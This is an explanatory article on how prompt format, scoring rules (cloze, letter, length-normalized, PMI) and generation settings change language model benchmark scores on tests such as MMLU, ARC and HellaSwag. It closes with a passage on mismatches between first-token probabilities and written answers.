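# How evaluation settings change what language model benchmarks measure

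## What does an evaluation of a language model consist of?

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It can write by picking continuations one after another. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. The usual score is the percentage of questions a model gets right. This score depends on both the questions and how the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator can present the same question as a blank to complete, an exam item with lettered options, or a request in a chat window, and can take the answer from the model's probabilities or from the text it writes.

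A few benchmarks appear in almost every comparison. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. ARC has real grade-school science questions, split into Easy and Challenge sets. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best ending to a short story or a set of instructions, and the benchmark's makers chose wrong endings that were hard for language models to distinguish from the right one. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school math word problems with numerical answers. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would help little. Many evaluators use only its 198-question "Diamond" subset.

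### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model can process a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most tokenizers treat a capital B at the start of a line and a capital B after a space as two different tokens, which matters when an evaluator scores a single letter.

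From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication, as Radford, Wu and colleagues set out in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2:

p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens of the text x, and the bar means "given". The product of many probabilities can become too small for a computer to store accurately, so evaluators add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of ln 0.5 + ln 0.2, about −2.3. A log-probability closer to zero means the answer is more likely.

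To generate text, the model needs a rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next token.

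An evaluator can get an answer from a model in two ways, described in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and ran a public ranking of them. The evaluator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to answers fixed in advance, or let the model write an answer and compare that text with the correct one.

### From base model to assistant

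Training a language model usually begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. At each position in the text, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues the document it is given. After a question, it may produce an answer, but it may equally produce a second question, since web pages full of questions are also common.

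Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner. Its first stage is normally instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe an early form called multitask finetuning in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*. Templates turn items from many existing datasets into requests in ordinary language, and the model trains on these requests and their correct responses. This stage is short compared with pretraining. In their experiments, it used 13 billion tokens, after 168 billion for pretraining.

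The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a second model that has learned which responses people prefer, or a program that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. Training with such programs produced the models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

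Post-trained models are also trained on text formatted with a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. Many templates also have a pair of markers around a block of "thinking" that precedes the answer. An evaluator who leaves the template out gives the model text unlike its post-training data, but one who includes it can no longer give a base model the identical prompt. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of whether models track a character's mistaken beliefs, first gave base and instruction-tuned models the same plain passage to continue, so that the prompt would not differ. Because this could be unfair to the tuned models, the study then retested 21 of them with questions in each model's own template. Holding the prompt constant and giving each model a prompt that suits it are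 both reasonable ways to make a comparison fair, but the same comparison can't do both.

### The five choices

An evaluation regime is the set of five choices an evaluator makes when testing a model: the model version, the prompt, the form of answer, the scoring rule and the number of tries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them, calls nearly the same thing an "evaluation protocol" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), but also includes the selection of questions.

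The model version includes the name, the stage of training and the settings used to run the model. Companies that run the same open model for customers may store its weights at different precision or allow it different lengths of text, and the Network's guidance warns that the capabilities they deliver can differ materially.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: the instructions, any solved examples, the question, and any chat template. A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt has a handful before the test question. Small formatting details also vary. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, reports that some evaluators write "Question:" and others "Q:", and that some label answer options "A." and others "(A)".

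*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a work on automatic grading, distinguishes several ways of getting an answer from a model. In the log-likelihood mode, the evaluator appends each candidate answer to the prompt and takes the one with the highest log-probability. In several other modes, the model writes its answer. Among these, the strict mode requires an exact form of words, and the free mode allows any format.

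The scoring rule then marks the output right or wrong. For probabilities, the rule defines which quantities to compare and whether to correct for length. For written answers, a program must first find the final answer in the response (answer extraction) and then compare it with the correct one. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), for example, grades GSM8K by exact match of the final number, but uses algebra software on a harder mathematics test so that any expression equivalent to the correct answer counts.

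When a model samples its answers, the score can depend on the number of attempts and how they are combined. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts. Its mean score on that question is 0.30. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five answers is correct, is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. A majority vote over the five answers could be right or wrong, depending on whether the wrong answers agree with one another. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation, because how a provider batches requests can still change the output.

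### One question under four regimes

Gu and colleagues illustrate the two ways of posing a multiple-choice question with an item from ARC-Easy about the Earth's core. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the answer is iron.

The first regime takes a base model and cloze scoring, which hides the list of options. This is the whole prompt:

```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
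Answer:
```

The evaluator appends " basalt", " iron", " magma" and " quartz" in turn and computes the log-probability of each. Because every additional token lowers the total, longer answers start at a disadvantage, and for ARC-Easy Gu and colleagues therefore divide by the number of characters, counting the leading space. The scored quantity for iron is

ln P(" iron" | prompt) / 5

and the model gets the point if this is the highest of the four. The division can change the outcome. With invented numbers, if " iron" had a log-probability of −2.0 and " basalt" −2.6, iron would win on the raw values and lose after the correction, at −0.40 against −0.37. The prompt is also slightly odd, in that it speaks of "the following materials" and none follow. Probability that the model places on "nickel" or "metal" counts for nothing.

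In the second regime the base model sees the options, after five solved examples, and the evaluator scores letters:

```
[five solved questions in this layout, each with its letter after "Answer:"]

Question: Earth's core is ... materials?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

(The dots shorten the question, which appears in full in the real prompt.) One solved example in the same format is about what the algae in a lichen supply to the fungus, and it ends with "Answer: B", for food. OLMES uses a fixed set of five hand-picked examples and balances their correct letters, so that the prompt does not contain, say, four As and one B. Scoring now compares the probabilities of four single tokens, the answer letters, and does not measure the probability of the word "iron". The model gets the point if P(" B" | prompt) is the largest of the four. Each label in the list has a space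 before it so that the B in the list is the same token as the B in the answer.

The third regime takes a post-trained model that writes a short answer. The user's turn could read:

```
Answer the following multiple-choice question with the option letter only.
[question and lettered options, as above]
Answer:
```

The instruction comes from *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (2026), which also tested recommendation models on general benchmarks. The chat template puts markers around the text and then adds one that opens the assistant's turn. The evaluator scores the string that the model returns. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, uses a typical procedure, with greedy decoding, a limit of 16 tokens, and a program that scans the output for option letters. Here, "B" or "B. iron" would earn the point, but "Iron." would not, because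 it contains no option letter.

In the fourth regime, the post-trained model reasons before it answers. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of exam questions in 91 languages, uses a system instruction (a text that precedes the user's request) to prompt this reasoning. The instruction directs the model to analyse the question and the options, allows any reasoning, and requires the answer on a line of its own, with the words "MUST put your answer inside the answer tag". The original instruction also names the country a question comes from, which is unnecessary for the question about the Earth's core. The question, the lettered options and a final "Answer:" follow. If a model family has a switch for thinking, the evaluators turn it on.

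A response might run through the density of the planet and the evidence of meteorites before it arrives at B. The evaluator scores only the letter in the tag. The reasoning gets no marks, but it does change the quantity under test. If r stands for a chain of reasoning, the chance of a correct answer is

P(B) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) · P(B | prompt, r)

where the sum runs over all the chains that the model might write. No one can compute that sum, so a single run gives one draw from it, right or wrong. Letter scoring reads P(B | prompt) directly, with no r in between.

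### How the conventions arose

These regimes came into use over about seven years, and each suited the models of its time. In its 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI used "zero-shot" to mean that it had not trained the model on data specific to a task and had used the task only as a final test, so the term described the training more than the prompt. Some of the tests already used cloze scoring. In the Children's Book Test, which removes a word from a sentence and offers ten candidates, Radford and colleagues computed the probability of each candidate together with the rest of the sentence and chose the candidate with the highest probability.

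The evaluation of GPT-3 brought solved examples into the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined the settings by how many examples the model saw at test time, with no change to its weights. Few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into a window of 2,048 tokens. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the likelihoods of the possible completions, usually per token. One-shot, or sometimes even zero-shot, seemed to them the fairest comparison with people, though they granted that zero-shot could be "unfairly hard" when even a human would want an example to see the answer's format.

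Instruction tuning removed much of that difficulty. In 2021, Google trained FLAN and the BigScience research collaboration trained T0 on many tasks phrased as requests, to improve zero-shot performance on tasks outside the training set. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT using responses written by people and reinforcement learning from human rankings. When a model reliably answers a request without examples, an evaluator has less need to provide five of them to show what an answer looks like.

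Commercial practice also favored having models write their answers, because many companies sell access to a model's text but withhold its probabilities. On a test of advanced mathematics, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranked the options by log-likelihood for open-weight models but had closed models write their answers, because the closed models' probabilities were unavailable. Comparing the two groups of models therefore also compares two evaluation methods.

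Post-trained models are now evaluated by default with zero-shot generation in a chat template, which avoids that problem because every model writes out its answer. Romanou and colleagues adopted this method because several of the commercial models they tested don't expose log-probabilities, and because scoring by log-probability can introduce biases from tokenization and length corrections. They concede that the choice may mix recall of regional knowledge, which they set out to measure, with the fine-grained instruction following that a model learns in post-training. But they argue that a model that can't follow such instructions is of little practical use.

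That is a fair defence if the claim is about assistants people will use, but it is weaker if the claim is about what a model knows. The benchmark's history also suggests that the mixing is a practical problem. Romanou and colleagues first accepted only a letter in a well-formed tag. After looking at the models' responses, they added a sequence of fallbacks that also accept a letter with the option's text inside the tag, a bare letter, or a phrase such as "the answer is B". Responses that match none of these score zero.

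*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports log-likelihood scores because its training method did not cover how to phrase reasoning in ordinary language, so scoring free-form writing would have mixed style with capability. *On-Policy Self-Training* uses two scoring methods on the same model, probabilities without thinking and written answers with it. It reports that answer extraction failed on 0% of responses both before and after training. This figure takes little work to produce and rules out extraction failures as the cause of a change in score. There is no general rule yet about which scores and checks to report. In January 2026, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

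### An ability and its display

In benchmarking, an ability is something a model can do under at least some reasonable conditions. The display of that ability is what the model does under the conditions of a particular test. Evaluators observe only the display and infer the ability from it.

GPT-2's results on LAMBADA are an early example of a score changing while the model's ability stayed the same. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, and GPT-2 at first got 52.66% right. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers were valid continuations of the sentence but could not have ended it. Nothing in the input indicated that the passage stopped there. A crude filter that barred common function words as answers raised accuracy to 63.24% without changing the model's weights, and so without improving its ability to use a long passage. Brown and colleagues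 later addressed the same problem by giving GPT-3 a prompt containing solved examples with a blank at the end.

*TCMQA* scores the same run in two ways, by the letter in the written answer and by the most probable letter at the first token. A model that has the right answer but misses the format fails by the first score and passes by the second, so a gap between them suggests a formatting failure that an evaluator might otherwise mistake for ignorance. Because the second score uses only the first token, it is of little use for a model that needs to reason before it can answer.

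A score can also overstate a model's ability. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that ranks the correct letter highest among A, B, C and D, and so earns the point under letter scoring, although its most probable next token overall is "Zygote". If the model had to write its own answer, it would get the question wrong. Letter scoring limits it to four possible answers, so even blind guessing would score 25% on average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators can err in both directions when they adjust a regime to bring out an ability. They may miss capabilities that a model doesn't display under default settings, or tune the prompt so closely to the test questions that the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

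A poor score is harder to interpret than a good one. Wang and colleagues observe that in zero-shot tests it can be difficult to tell whether the prompt or the model is at fault. Testing the model under a second regime helps. If it succeeds there, with a score well above chance, then it has the ability and the first test failed to reveal it. A second failure makes it more likely that the model lacks the ability, but doesn't prove it, because a prompt that hasn't been tried might still work.

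## Why does the same multiple-choice test give different scores?

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public ranking noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B, which led the ranking at the time, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. The questions and the model were the same. Hugging Face found that the difference came from the programs that ran the test, which used slightly different prompts and scored the answers differently.

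### Four ways to score one question

MMLU includes a question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. Option A, the correct one, is "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option C is "via hexokinase". An evaluator can score a question like this in at least four ways.

Cloze scoring, as in the question about the Earth's core, leaves the list of options out of the prompt and ranks the option texts by log-probability. The model can't compare GLUT4 with hexokinase because it sees only one of them at a time. For the same reason, Gu and colleagues point out, cloze scoring can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

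In letter scoring, the model sees the list of options and ranks the four letters rather than the text of the options, so an option's length doesn't matter. But the score then also depends on a separate skill, matching the option the model favours to its letter.

A program can also show the options and then score the whole line, "A. via protein transporters called GLUT4". The log-probability of that line has two parts:

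ln P(letter | prompt) + ln P(option text | prompt, letter)

If the model reliably copies the option's text after the letter, the text adds almost nothing to the option's score, and the result is close to letter scoring. Otherwise, the option's length and wording affect the score again.

When the model has to generate a letter, the program checks whether the text it writes is the right letter. A model can rank the right letter above the others and still lose the point because its answer begins with "The".

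### Three programs for MMLU

Hugging Face ran three programs on the same models, all with five solved examples in the prompt. The original program, from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley, scored only the answer letters. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, had the model generate a letter. The Harness, a program by the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, ran the tests for the public ranking. Its January 2023 version scored each letter together with its option text.

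| Model | Original (letter scoring) | HELM (generated letter) | Harness (letter plus text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B under the Harness but lost to it under the other two programs. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scoring rule. For example, the Harness left out the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices:". But differences this small probably don't explain a loss of 15 points.

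The three weakest models in the table did better when the program scored full answers. A model that hasn't learned to answer with letters gives A, B, C and D probabilities that have little to do with the question, so it scores near the 25% expected from guessing. These models were close to that level under letter scoring. Adding the option's text lets the score reflect which words tend to follow which, and even a weak model has learned that in pretraining. These word patterns are a poor guide to hard exam questions, but they work better than choosing a letter at random.

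Scoring the option's text along with its letter is more likely to lower a strong model's score. In an invented example, a model gives the correct letter C a probability of 0.5 and the letter B 0.3, then copies each token of the option's text with a probability of 0.95. If option C has 15 tokens of text and option B has three, the log-probabilities add up to −0.69 − 0.77 = −1.46 for C and −1.20 − 0.15 = −1.36 for B. The model is marked wrong for choosing B, although it would have chosen C on the letters alone. This may have happened to LLaMA-65B.

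Hugging Face considered favouring the program with the highest average score, which was the original, but worried that limiting the answer to four letters might help weaker models too much. Its own table doesn't support this concern, since the weakest models scored lowest under the two letter-based programs. The ranking eventually moved to an updated Harness that works like the original program.

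In 2024, Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models by having them generate the letter of each answer, because several companies no longer gave access to token probabilities. The retest scores differed from the developers' own by up to 5 points. Claude 2.1 fell from 78.5% to 73.5% and GPT-4 from 86.4% to 82.4%, while Llama 2 70B moved by 0.6 points. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they added an instruction to give a single letter. Some developers had also used more elaborate methods for their own models. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with a method based on chain of thought, and 83.7% with the usual five examples.

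### Correcting cloze scores

Dividing by the number of characters, as OLMES does for ARC-Easy, is only one way to correct a cloze score. Gu and colleagues list four scores in common use for an option a and a question q, the first of them uncorrected:

```
none:       ln P(a | q)
token:      ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
character:  ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
PMI:        ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | "Answer:")
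```

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more likely one thing becomes once another is given. Here it compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after "Answer:" alone.

The choice can decide which option wins. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. The question is why bread rises.

| Option | Tokens | Characters | ln P(a given q) | Per token | Per character | ln P(a given "Answer:") | PMI |
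|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | 1 | 4 | −2.0 | −2.00 | −0.50 | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| because it does | 3 | 15 | −2.7 | −0.90 | −0.18 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
| yeast releases carbon dioxide | 4 | 29 | −6.0 | −1.50 | −0.21 | −14.0 | +8.0 |

(The character counts leave out the leading space. Including it changes none of the winners.)

"Heat" has the highest raw score, mostly because it is short. Dividing the score by the number of tokens or characters puts "because it does" first, since each of its words is easy to predict from the one before. Only PMI ranks the yeast answer first, because the question makes that answer almost 3,000 times as likely as it is without the question, compared with about seven times for "heat" and about 1.3 times for "because it does".

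Dividing an answer's score by its length replaces one bias with another. *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares models' scores for pairs of sentences, makes this point about tokenizers. In its experiments, "himself" took two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns took one, so a comparison of two sentences could depend on how the tokenizer split a word. For models that take images as well as text, *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that both length normalisation and pointwise mutual information (PMI) raised accuracy when the correct option was shorter and lowered it when the correct option was longer. On average, accuracy rose slightly or fell.

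### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) made the argument for PMI in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", which is also a rare phrase, so it can score lower than a wrong option made of more common words. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the other option was written as "U.S. of A."

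Holtzman and colleagues took the log-probability of each option after the question and subtracted its log-probability after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "because" for questions about causes. They tested this method on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, without solved examples. It gave the best or joint best score on 62% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model's size. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the largest GPT-3 got 33.2% right with raw probability, 43.8% with probability per token and 58.0% with the subtraction.

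Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition between wordings altogether. In COPA, a test of cause and effect, they swapped the two halves of each item, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each of two possible beginnings. All the scoring methods then gave identical results, as they must with a single fixed continuation, because every correction is the same for both options. Holtzman and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that competition had held the raw scores down, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If competition had been the main problem, raw scores should have risen after the swap. They rose for four of the eight models, stayed level for one and fell for three, though the less natural wording of the swapped items may have hidden some of the benefit.

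PMI also fails on some tests. On HellaSwag, the largest GPT-3 model scored 77.2% when endings were ranked by per-token probability, but 53.5% when they were ranked by PMI. A program generated HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many of them fit the topic but sound odd even without the context. An ending's probability without the context helps identify these odd endings, but PMI subtracts it out.

For this reason OLMES, the standard by Gu and colleagues, sets a correction for each benchmark. They compared the four scores on 15 base models. For every model, dividing by characters gave the best result on HellaSwag, and PMI gave the best result on OpenBookQA. OLMES uses the raw score on BoolQ, where the answers are "yes" and "no", even though dividing by characters sometimes raised accuracy, because it helped only by favoring "yes", which has one more letter than "no".

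### Why small models need cloze scoring

Switching between cloze and letter scoring often changes a score more than any of these corrections does. On ARC-Challenge, the harder half of the ARC science questions, Llama3-8B scored 60.2% in Hugging Face's ranking, which used cloze scoring with 25 examples. Meta reported 78.6% using letter scoring, also with 25 examples. Under OLMES, which uses five examples, the model scored 79.3%. Llama3-8B was 11 points ahead of the older Llama2-13B in Meta's figures, but less than one point ahead in the ranking, where Llama2-13B scored 59.4%.

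Gu and colleagues ran both formats on the same models, with the same five examples. These are some of their results on ARC-Challenge, in percent:

| Base model | Letter scoring | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 67.3 | 56.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 |

Falcon-7B scores close to chance with letter scoring and well above it with cloze scoring, so letter scoring fails to measure some of the model's science knowledge. Cloze scoring, however, understates the ability of strong models. Llama3-70B scores almost 25 points lower with it than with letter scoring.

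The same change happens while a single model trains. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU questions. Early in training, its letter scores were random, but its cloze scores were already informative. It began to learn the letter format after about 400 billion tokens, and by late training its letter scores were much higher, while its cloze scores had levelled off. Cloze scoring works early because it relies on predicting a likely continuation of a text, which the model learns in pretraining, whereas using the letters takes additional learning.

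OLMES therefore runs both formats and reports the better result for each model and benchmark. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of Allen Institute models, follows the same rule. The rule sensibly avoids scoring a model at chance because of the format, but it complicates comparisons near the point where the better result switches from cloze scoring to letters. Under the rule, Llama2-7B gets 54.2 with cloze scoring and Llama2-13B gets 67.3 with letters. The larger model leads by only 2 points when both use cloze scoring, so much of the reported 13-point difference may reflect skill with the letter format rather than knowledge of science.

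This matters most to developers, who train small models on several bodies of text and choose the text whose model scores best. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) show how much that choice can depend on the evaluation. They tested six Norwegian models with 2 billion parameters, which differed only in their training data, under two reasonable setups. One used cloze scoring and counted correct answers, while the other used the letter format and recorded the probability of the correct answer. The two rankings disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs of models, and the training data that came first under the cloze setup came last under the other. The setups also differed in how they corrected for length and averaged the tasks, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the format alone.

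To choose between setups, Qian and colleagues looked for scores that rise as training continues, are clearly above chance and rank models in the same order from one checkpoint to the next. Cloze scoring suited small models by these criteria, and the letter format became more competitive in models with 7 billion parameters or more. For small models, they also favoured the probability of the correct answer over accuracy, because accuracy doesn't change until the correct option becomes the most probable. These criteria test whether a score is steady enough to guide training, but not whether it measures the right ability, since a steady preference for some style of writing could also produce a steady score.

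### Choosing the format by question

Which format gives the higher score depends on the benchmark as well as the model's size. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models and eight benchmarks, without solved examples. Averaged over the models, scores were higher with letters on ARC, MMLU (63.6%, against 40.1% with cloze scoring), OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Cloze scoring gave higher scores on HellaSwag (70.8%, against 34.4% with letters) and on PIQA and WinoGrande, two tests of everyday reasoning with two options per question.

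The pattern makes sense because many exam questions ask "which of the following" and are hard to answer without the list of options, while HellaSwag asks for the continuation of a text, which a language model already predicts. Turning HellaSwag into lettered questions adds a step that a model may have had little practice with.

Lee and colleagues then tried to choose the format separately for each question. They first wrote rules based on grammar, which assigned cloze scoring to questions where an option could complete the sentence, and trained a small classifier to apply them. This usually lowered accuracy compared with the better single format for the benchmark, by 17 points on OpenBookQA and 8 on MMLU. They trained a second classifier on the tested models' results, using the format in which each model had answered a training question correctly or with more confidence. It raised accuracy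 by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, and lowered it by 1.2 on MMLU. Lee and colleagues conclude that people can't easily tell from a question which format a model will do better with.

The problem with this conclusion is that the classifier, as described, receives the position of the correct answer along with the question and options. It can use that position to pick a format in which the model happens to be right. For example, if a model always answers A under letter scoring, the classifier can send every question whose answer is A to letter scoring, where the model gets full marks, and the rest to cloze scoring. On WinoGrande, the small model Qwen3 0.6B scored 52.9% in its better format, barely above chance, and 81.2% with the classifier. Sorting questions this way would be enough to reach about 76% if half the answers were A. The differences between benchmarks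 don't depend on the classifier and are well supported. The gains from choosing a format for each question still need to be tested with a classifier that isn't given the answer.

### Scoring several wordings of each option

Another approach keeps cloze scoring and changes the options. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) studied how much a score depends on whether the benchmark's wording resembles a model's training text. They trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same documents, machine-translated for the Spanish models, and fitted a tokenizer to each language. The models could therefore learn the same facts, to the extent that the translation preserved the content.

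The English model with 1 billion parameters still scored 5.3 points higher on ARC-Easy than its Spanish counterpart, each tested in its own language. The usual corrections didn't remove the gap, which was 5.9 points with per-character normalization, 8.0 with per-token normalization and 4.4 with PMI. When the models wrote their answers after seeing five examples, they scored almost the same, 33.1% and 33.2%. Part of the gap came from the prompt, which used the English words "Question" and "Answer" even for the Spanish model. Switching to Spanish words and adding five solved examples reduced the gap in raw scores to 1.8 points.

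Their method, ParaEval, deals with the wording of the options. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes about five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong. The program computes the log-probability of each version and gives the option the score of its best one:

score(aᵢ) = maxⱼ ln P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q)

Here aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is version j of option i, and the original wording is one of the versions. The option with the highest score is the model's answer.

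In a question on ecological relationships, the correct option, "parasite-host", had a log-probability of −4.2, lower than the −3.6 for "mutualism", so the model answered wrongly. The paraphrase "parasitism" had −0.5, which made the answer correct. Using paraphrases can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In another question, the correct option, "the direction of the motion", had −7.2, and a wrong option, "the amount of distance traveled during motion", had −20.8. The wrong option's clumsy wording had been helping the model, because its paraphrase "distance traveled" had −4.4, higher than the correct option. On ARC-Easy, 102 of the English model's answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

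Paraphrasing the wrong options too is essential. When Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased only the correct ones, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points for the smallest models, because the correct option had more chances to be chosen. Some of that advantage may remain in ParaEval, since Claude also writes a free-form answer to each question, which is added to the correct option's versions if it is right. But the English score on ARC-Easy fell under ParaEval, so this can't be the main effect.

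With ParaEval, the gap between the English and Spanish models shrank to about half a point or less on all four benchmarks, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For the smallest models, the MMLU gap fell from 2.7 points to 0.5. Janeiro and colleagues also trained an English model on text translated into Spanish and back, which changes the wording but not the language. On HellaSwag, it scored 4.4 points below the ordinary English model under standard scoring and 1.3 points above it under ParaEval. These results are for raw log-probabilities. When the log-probabilities were divided by the number of characters, a gap of 2.5 points between English and Spanish remained on ARC-Easy even with the paraphrases, so the length correction still matters.

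ParaEval narrowed the gap less for four larger open models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters. These models scored 3.0 to 7.3 points higher in English than in Spanish on ARC-Challenge, and ParaEval reduced the English–Spanish gaps on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by only 14% to 32%. Adding paraphrases from two more language models helped. For Qwen2.5-72B, the ARC-Challenge gap fell from 4.4 points to 1.9. But these models weren't trained on matched English and Spanish data, so the remaining gap could come from wording that the paraphrases missed or from facts that the models learned only in English.

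## Do a model's probabilities agree with the answers it writes?

Because of post-training, an assistant may begin its reply with "Sure" or "The correct answer is", or reason for several paragraphs before answering. Letter scoring compares the probabilities of the answer letters only at the first position of the reply, where the model may be about to write something other than a letter.

### What the first token measures

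Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 as its first token, "The" 0.049, and the four letters 0.001 between them, with B slightly ahead. (The numbers are invented.) Letter scoring records B. When the model writes its reply, it begins "Sure! The answer is", and at that point C might have a probability of 0.9. The two methods read different quantities:

```
letter scoring:  P(C | prompt)
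written answer:  P(C | prompt, "Sure! The answer is")
```

Letter scoring finds the letter the model would favour if its reply began with a bare letter, but this model's replies almost never begin that way. The method is better suited to a base model with five solved examples in its prompt, because every example has a letter directly after "Answer:".

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model's first-token probabilities can fail to match its written answer. In the reply "I believe the answer is A", the first token isn't an option. In "A possible answer could be C", the first token looks like option A but is an article.

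The choice of first token can also be a matter of style. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their answers to GSM8K's math problems with different tokens. The instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its 20th most likely about 0.0000003, yet it solved nearly the same share of problems whichever token it had to start with. The base model's probabilities were more spread out and more closely related to accuracy, which fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the 20th.

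### How often the two answers differ

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions and 414 survey questions about public issues, each with its options in ten different orders. For each reply, they compared the option letter with the highest probability at the first token with the option chosen in the text, which a trained classifier identified. On MMLU, the two differed for 9.0% of replies from Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% from Llama2-7B-Chat, although the prompt told the models to "only give a single letter". On the survey questions, the mismatch for Llama2-7B-Chat reached 66.2%, partly because the model often refused to answer.

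Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Gemma-7B, which had a mismatch rate of 56.8%. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so they also read the letter probabilities at its third token. Answers from those probabilities were slightly steadier, but still less steady than the text answers.

| Model | Mismatch on MMLU | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
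| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

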